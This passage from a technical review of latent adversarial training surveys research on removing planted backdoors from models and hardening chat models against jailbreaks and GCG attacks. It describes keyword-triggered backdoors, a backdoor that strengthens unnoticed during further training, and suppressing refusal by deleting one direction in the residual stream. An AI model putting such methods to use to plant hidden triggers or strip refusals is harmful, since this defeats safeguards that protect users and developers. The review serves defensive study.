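In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on data that planted eight backdoors. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: PGD on the input (pixels for images, embeddings for text), PGD on a hidden layer, or random noise at the hidden layer with the same norm as the PGD perturbations. Finally, they measured performance on ordinary data, on unfamiliar attacks and on the backdoors. They repeated this for many budgets and compared the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness.

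In the two text models, they perturbed the residual stream near the start of the network, at layer 3 of 24 in the text classifier DeBERTa-v3-large and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat. They chose these layers by trying many. In DeBERTa, most early layers worked fairly well. In Llama, perturbing the residual stream worked better than perturbing the attention queries, keys or values.

For the image classifier, a ResNet-50, they instead perturbed the state after the last block of layers, where only averaging and a linear map remain before the softmax. The loss is convex in that state, so a single step could probably have done nearly as well as PGD if the budget was small.

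The table compares PGD on hidden states with PGD on the input. The percentages show how much more LAT increased the area under the curve of best trade-offs than PGD on the input did.

| Task | Unfamiliar attacks or unwanted text | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | LAT better by 68% | LAT better by 68% (patches) and 1.5% (natural features) |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries | LAT better by 1.1% | LAT better by 1.0% |
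| Chat, Anthropic-HH data | No clear difference | LAT better |
| Chat, BeaverTails data | LAT better | Embedding perturbation better |

The gains for text classification are small. LAT also had an advantage because the researchers could choose the best layer for it, while embedding perturbation can be applied in only one place. LAT did best when the trade-off was balanced, but the other two methods were sometimes better at the extremes.

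The two chat experiments used the same eight backdoors, each a keyword followed by a nonsense sentence, but gave opposite results. Casper and colleagues do not explain why. The outcome seems to depend on the fine-tuning data as much as on where the perturbation enters.

In some chat runs, the second stage strengthened the backdoors, so the model's loss on the planted sentences fell. This happened with all three kinds of perturbation, including random noise, so the gradient alone cannot be the cause. Hubinger and colleagues had found something similar when they trained a backdoored language model on adversarial prompts. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to notice the change.

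Casper and colleagues measured success in the chat experiments by the loss on given texts, and they did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They also found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than input perturbation. Rescaling the perturbation by how much each coordinate normally varies made no clear difference.

### Training against a specific harmful answer

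The adversary in those experiments was untargeted, so it could raise the loss by making the model produce nonsense. Training a model to resist this may do little to prevent fluent, harmful answers. In targeted LAT, the adversary is instead optimized to make the model produce a particular bad answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, using prompts paired with both a harmless and a harmful answer.

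Write y for the harmless answer and ỹ for the harmful one. One version of the inner problem is

maximise L(h + δ, y) − L(h + δ, ỹ) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The adversary makes the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely. The weight update does the reverse, with δ held fixed. Sheshadri and colleagues also use benign examples, which help the model keep its ordinary abilities.

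They report that targeted LAT improved resistance to jailbreaks more than R2D2, a method that trains on adversarial text, with orders of magnitude less computation. It also helped remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Finally, it made models better at forgetting selected knowledge and made that knowledge harder to reteach.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* later tested targeted LAT on four chat models against twelve jailbreak methods. Safety in the table is 100 minus the average harmfulness score of the answers. Utility is the average of scores for fluency, instruction following and general knowledge.

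| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 74.2 | 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 84.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 84.2 | 35.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 83.1 |

Llama became almost perfectly safe by this measure, but its instruction-following score fell from 84.5 to 17.4 and its fluency score from 99.8 to 31.6. Its safety is trivial because it can no longer write properly. Qwen lost almost nothing but gained less safety.

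The paper describes a single configuration for all four models, with a budget of 6. The norms of hidden states differ greatly between models, so this budget may have allowed a large perturbation in Llama and a mild one in Qwen. Tuning the budget for each model might have given better trade-offs. The results show that LAT settings do not transfer safely from one model to another.

He and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2 on classifiers that label film reviews positive or negative. With only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks point in the same direction, because making the right label less likely makes the wrong one more likely. The table shows how often GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose extra words, changed a correct answer.

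| Model | No defence | R2D2 | PGD on embeddings | LAT | R2D2's computation relative to LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 22 times |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 5 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 6 times |

LAT was the most robust method in all three models and needed much less computation than R2D2, though the reduction reached a factor of ten only in the largest model. The comparison with embedding perturbation is harder to interpret because LAT updated every weight, while the embedding method trained only small added matrices on a compressed copy of the model.

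LAT did much worse on a third dataset, where the task is to tell whether two passwords match. GCG still succeeded 88% of the time against Pythia-1.4B after LAT, compared with 92% without any defence and 4% after R2D2. The inputs were only 12 to 20 tokens long and the attack added ten more, so it changed a large part of each input. A small region around the hidden state probably does not cover a change of that size.

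### What happens to refusal

Training on perturbed hidden states also changes how a model represents the behaviour that the training protects. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal of harmful requests in chat models depends mostly on one direction in the residual stream, so someone who can edit the activations can suppress refusal by removing that direction.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how LAT affects this direction. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat with Casper and colleagues' code, perturbing either the embeddings or the fourth layer. They compared the hidden states for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and measured how much of the variation in the differences lay along the two most important directions. They also removed each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of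 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

| Training | Variation along the top two directions | Requests still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 54% | 20.4% |
| Embedding perturbation | 49% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 74% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more. The direction they took from the LAT model was also the most effective one against the other two models. They conclude that LAT gives the model a more precise representation of refusal, which also makes refusal easier to remove.

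The gap between LAT and ordinary safety training could be due to chance, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The advantage of embedding perturbation is much clearer. All of these results come from one older model and one kind of attack.

Casper and colleagues were not trying to stop an attacker inside the model, so the finding does not contradict their aim. The finding matters more for models with downloadable weights, for which perturbing the embeddings may be the safer choice.

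### Budgets from 0.05 to 6

Papers from 2026 use similar numbers of steps but very different budgets.

| Work and model | Place of δ | Steps | ε | Step size or learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, three models | Embeddings | 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| He and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B | Layer 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 4 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-3B | Layer 8 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
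| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, four models | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 16 | 6.0 | 0.001 |

In a sixth setting, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) uses LAT to stop a model from repeating names, places and other sensitive details in a document. The adversary perturbs four layers, at roughly 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the model's depth, to make a leak more likely. It takes eight steps with ε = 2 and a learning rate of 0.001. The weight update makes the leak less likely and keeps the predictions close to the original model's. The complete system, which also checks and rewrites suspicious outputs, leaked almost nothing and lost less than six percentage points of accuracy on general questions.

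The budgets cannot be used to rank these models by the strength of the perturbations they trained on, because ε has no fixed meaning inside a network. The papers also divide the budget differently. He et al. perturb only the last 20 tokens. If the hidden states of these tokens share a budget of 1 equally, each moves by about 0.22, which would rotate a state of length 10 by 1.3 degrees. Perturbing four layers at once does more damage than the same budget at a single layer.

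A large budget can have no effect if the steps are too short to reach its limit. The embedding attack of He and colleagues takes ten steps of 0.005, which add up to exactly its budget of 0.05, so a perturbation that starts at zero reaches the limit only if every step points in the same direction.

A learning rate makes this harder to judge, because the step length then depends on the update rule. If the adversary uses Adam, a common optimiser that moves each coordinate by about the learning rate per step, sixteen steps at a learning rate of 0.001 move each coordinate by at most about 0.016. A state with 4,096 coordinates therefore moves a distance of at most about 1. A budget of 6 per token would never take effect, while a budget of 6 for a whole sequence would do so above about 35 tokens. A useful comparison would therefore report how far the states moved as a fraction of their length.

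Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, avoid the problem by setting a budget for the loss instead of the perturbation. They want chat models to answer equally well however a user phrases a question. A paraphrase should move the hidden state without making the correct answer much less likely, so their inner problem is

maximise ‖δ‖ over all δ with |L(h + δ) − L(h)| ≤ ε.

No simple formula gives the nearest δ that satisfies the limit, so projection does not work here. Fu and Barez instead subtract a penalty for violating the limit, weighted by λ, from the objective. They alternate between a gradient step on δ and an update of λ, which grows when the loss has changed by more than the limit and shrinks otherwise. A budget of 0.05 then means the same change in loss at every layer and in every model.

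They tested the method on 100 questions with ten paraphrases each, and measured how often a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, worst phrasing | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst phrasing | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.44% | 15.39% | 0.01% | 12.62% |
| LAT | 2.04% | 14.98% | 1.38% | 12.06% |
| Fu and Barez's method | 1.99% | 15.48% | 1.59% | 14.05% |

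The improvements are too small to rely on. In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8B, the same method scored 4.98% on the worst phrasing, so the paper's two figures for the method differ by more than its gain over ordinary training. The clearer benefit is that the new method preserves accuracy on other tasks. LAT lowered Llama's accuracy on easy science questions from 80.3% to 62.8%, while the new method left it at 81.0%. The choice of layer also had little effect on the new method's average score, whereas Casper and colleagues found that LAT was sensitive to it.

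### A smaller model to compute the perturbation

PGD adds a lot of computation to LAT because every step runs most of the model forwards and backwards. He et al. estimate that eight steps account for about two-thirds of the total. Their July 2026 paper tries to reduce this by running PGD on a smaller surrogate model and adding the resulting δ to the hidden states of the full model.

The surrogate is the full model with some neurons removed from its feed-forward layers. To decide which neurons to keep, He and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient and sum the absolute values over a small set of examples. This product is the attribution-patching estimate of the effect of setting the neuron's activation to zero. The linear approximation is therefore used both to choose the surrogate and to compute each PGD step.

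They also prove, under smoothness assumptions, that the scores of the missing neurons bound the progress PGD loses by using the surrogate. The bound accumulates over the steps, so a poor surrogate does more harm in a longer attack.

Removing a quarter of the neurons in Pythia-1.4B cut the computation for each training update by about 20%. The table shows GCG's success rate against the trained classifiers, so lower is better.

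| Neurons removed | Film reviews | Spam detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 25% | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | 89% | 76% |

The choice of neurons mattered greatly. When He and colleagues removed a random quarter of them instead, GCG succeeded 95% of the time on the film reviews, almost as often as against an undefended model. Training on perturbations from a bad surrogate therefore gave almost no protection, even though the perturbations were full size.

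For spam, the surrogate gave a more robust classifier than the full model did. He and colleagues suggest that pruning removed neurons that added noise to the gradient. Each figure comes from only 100 examples, so the rise from 26% to 33% on the film reviews could be chance, but the fall from 26% to 8% is harder to attribute to chance. As in the experiment with 3 to 11 steps, a more exact solution to the inner problem did not always give a better model.

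For a further saving, the paper combines the surrogate with training a small correction to the hidden states at one layer, rather than updating all the weights. The correction has about 0.01% as many parameters as the model. It has to cover many tokens. When it covered only the last token of a film review, GCG succeeded 61% of the time, because attention carried the attack's effect over from earlier tokens. Covering the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%.

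Together, the two changes reduced computation by 16% in Llama-3.1-8B, 41% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 31% in Pythia-1.4B, and cut peak memory by more than half. The models were less robust, however. GCG succeeded 15%, 26% and 33% of the time on film reviews, respectively, compared with 2%, 10% and 14% after full LAT. In Pythia, most of this loss came from training so few parameters, since GCG's success rate was already 26% before any pruning.

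### Whether one step would be enough

Taking fewer steps would save more compute than shrinking the model. Assume that running a layer forwards, passing the gradient back through it and computing its weight gradients each take one unit. In a 32-layer model with a perturbation after layer 4, each PGD step takes 2 × 28 = 56 units, so eight steps take 448. The clean and perturbed training passes add about 190. PGD is therefore about 70% of the total, close to the two-thirds that He and colleagues estimate. Using one step would cut the total by roughly 60%, from about 640 units to about 250.

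A literature search found no experiment that compares one gradient step with several on the hidden states of a large language model. The closest evidence, from image classifiers and word embeddings, is mixed.

Kumari and colleagues found PGD clearly better than a single FGSM step at a hidden layer of an image classifier. Other choices mattered much less. Replacing the ℓ∞ budget with an ℓ2 budget changed accuracy under attack from 53.84% to 53.46%, and picking one of four layers at random for each update gave 53.50%. Park and Lee's one-step method, however, came fairly close to multi-step training. In the text experiments of Yang and colleagues, one step beat five, but the one-step training ran for more epochs.

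Single-step training could work better or worse in language models than in image classifiers. LAT usually starts from a trained model and makes relatively few updates (500 in the test on four chat models), which may leave less time for catastrophic overfitting to develop. But a perturbation at layer 4 passes through many attention steps, where a single gradient can be badly wrong. The missing experiment would train the same model with one gradient step and with eight, at the same layer and with the same budget. It would then attack both models with many PGD steps from several random starts, and with text attacks not used in training.
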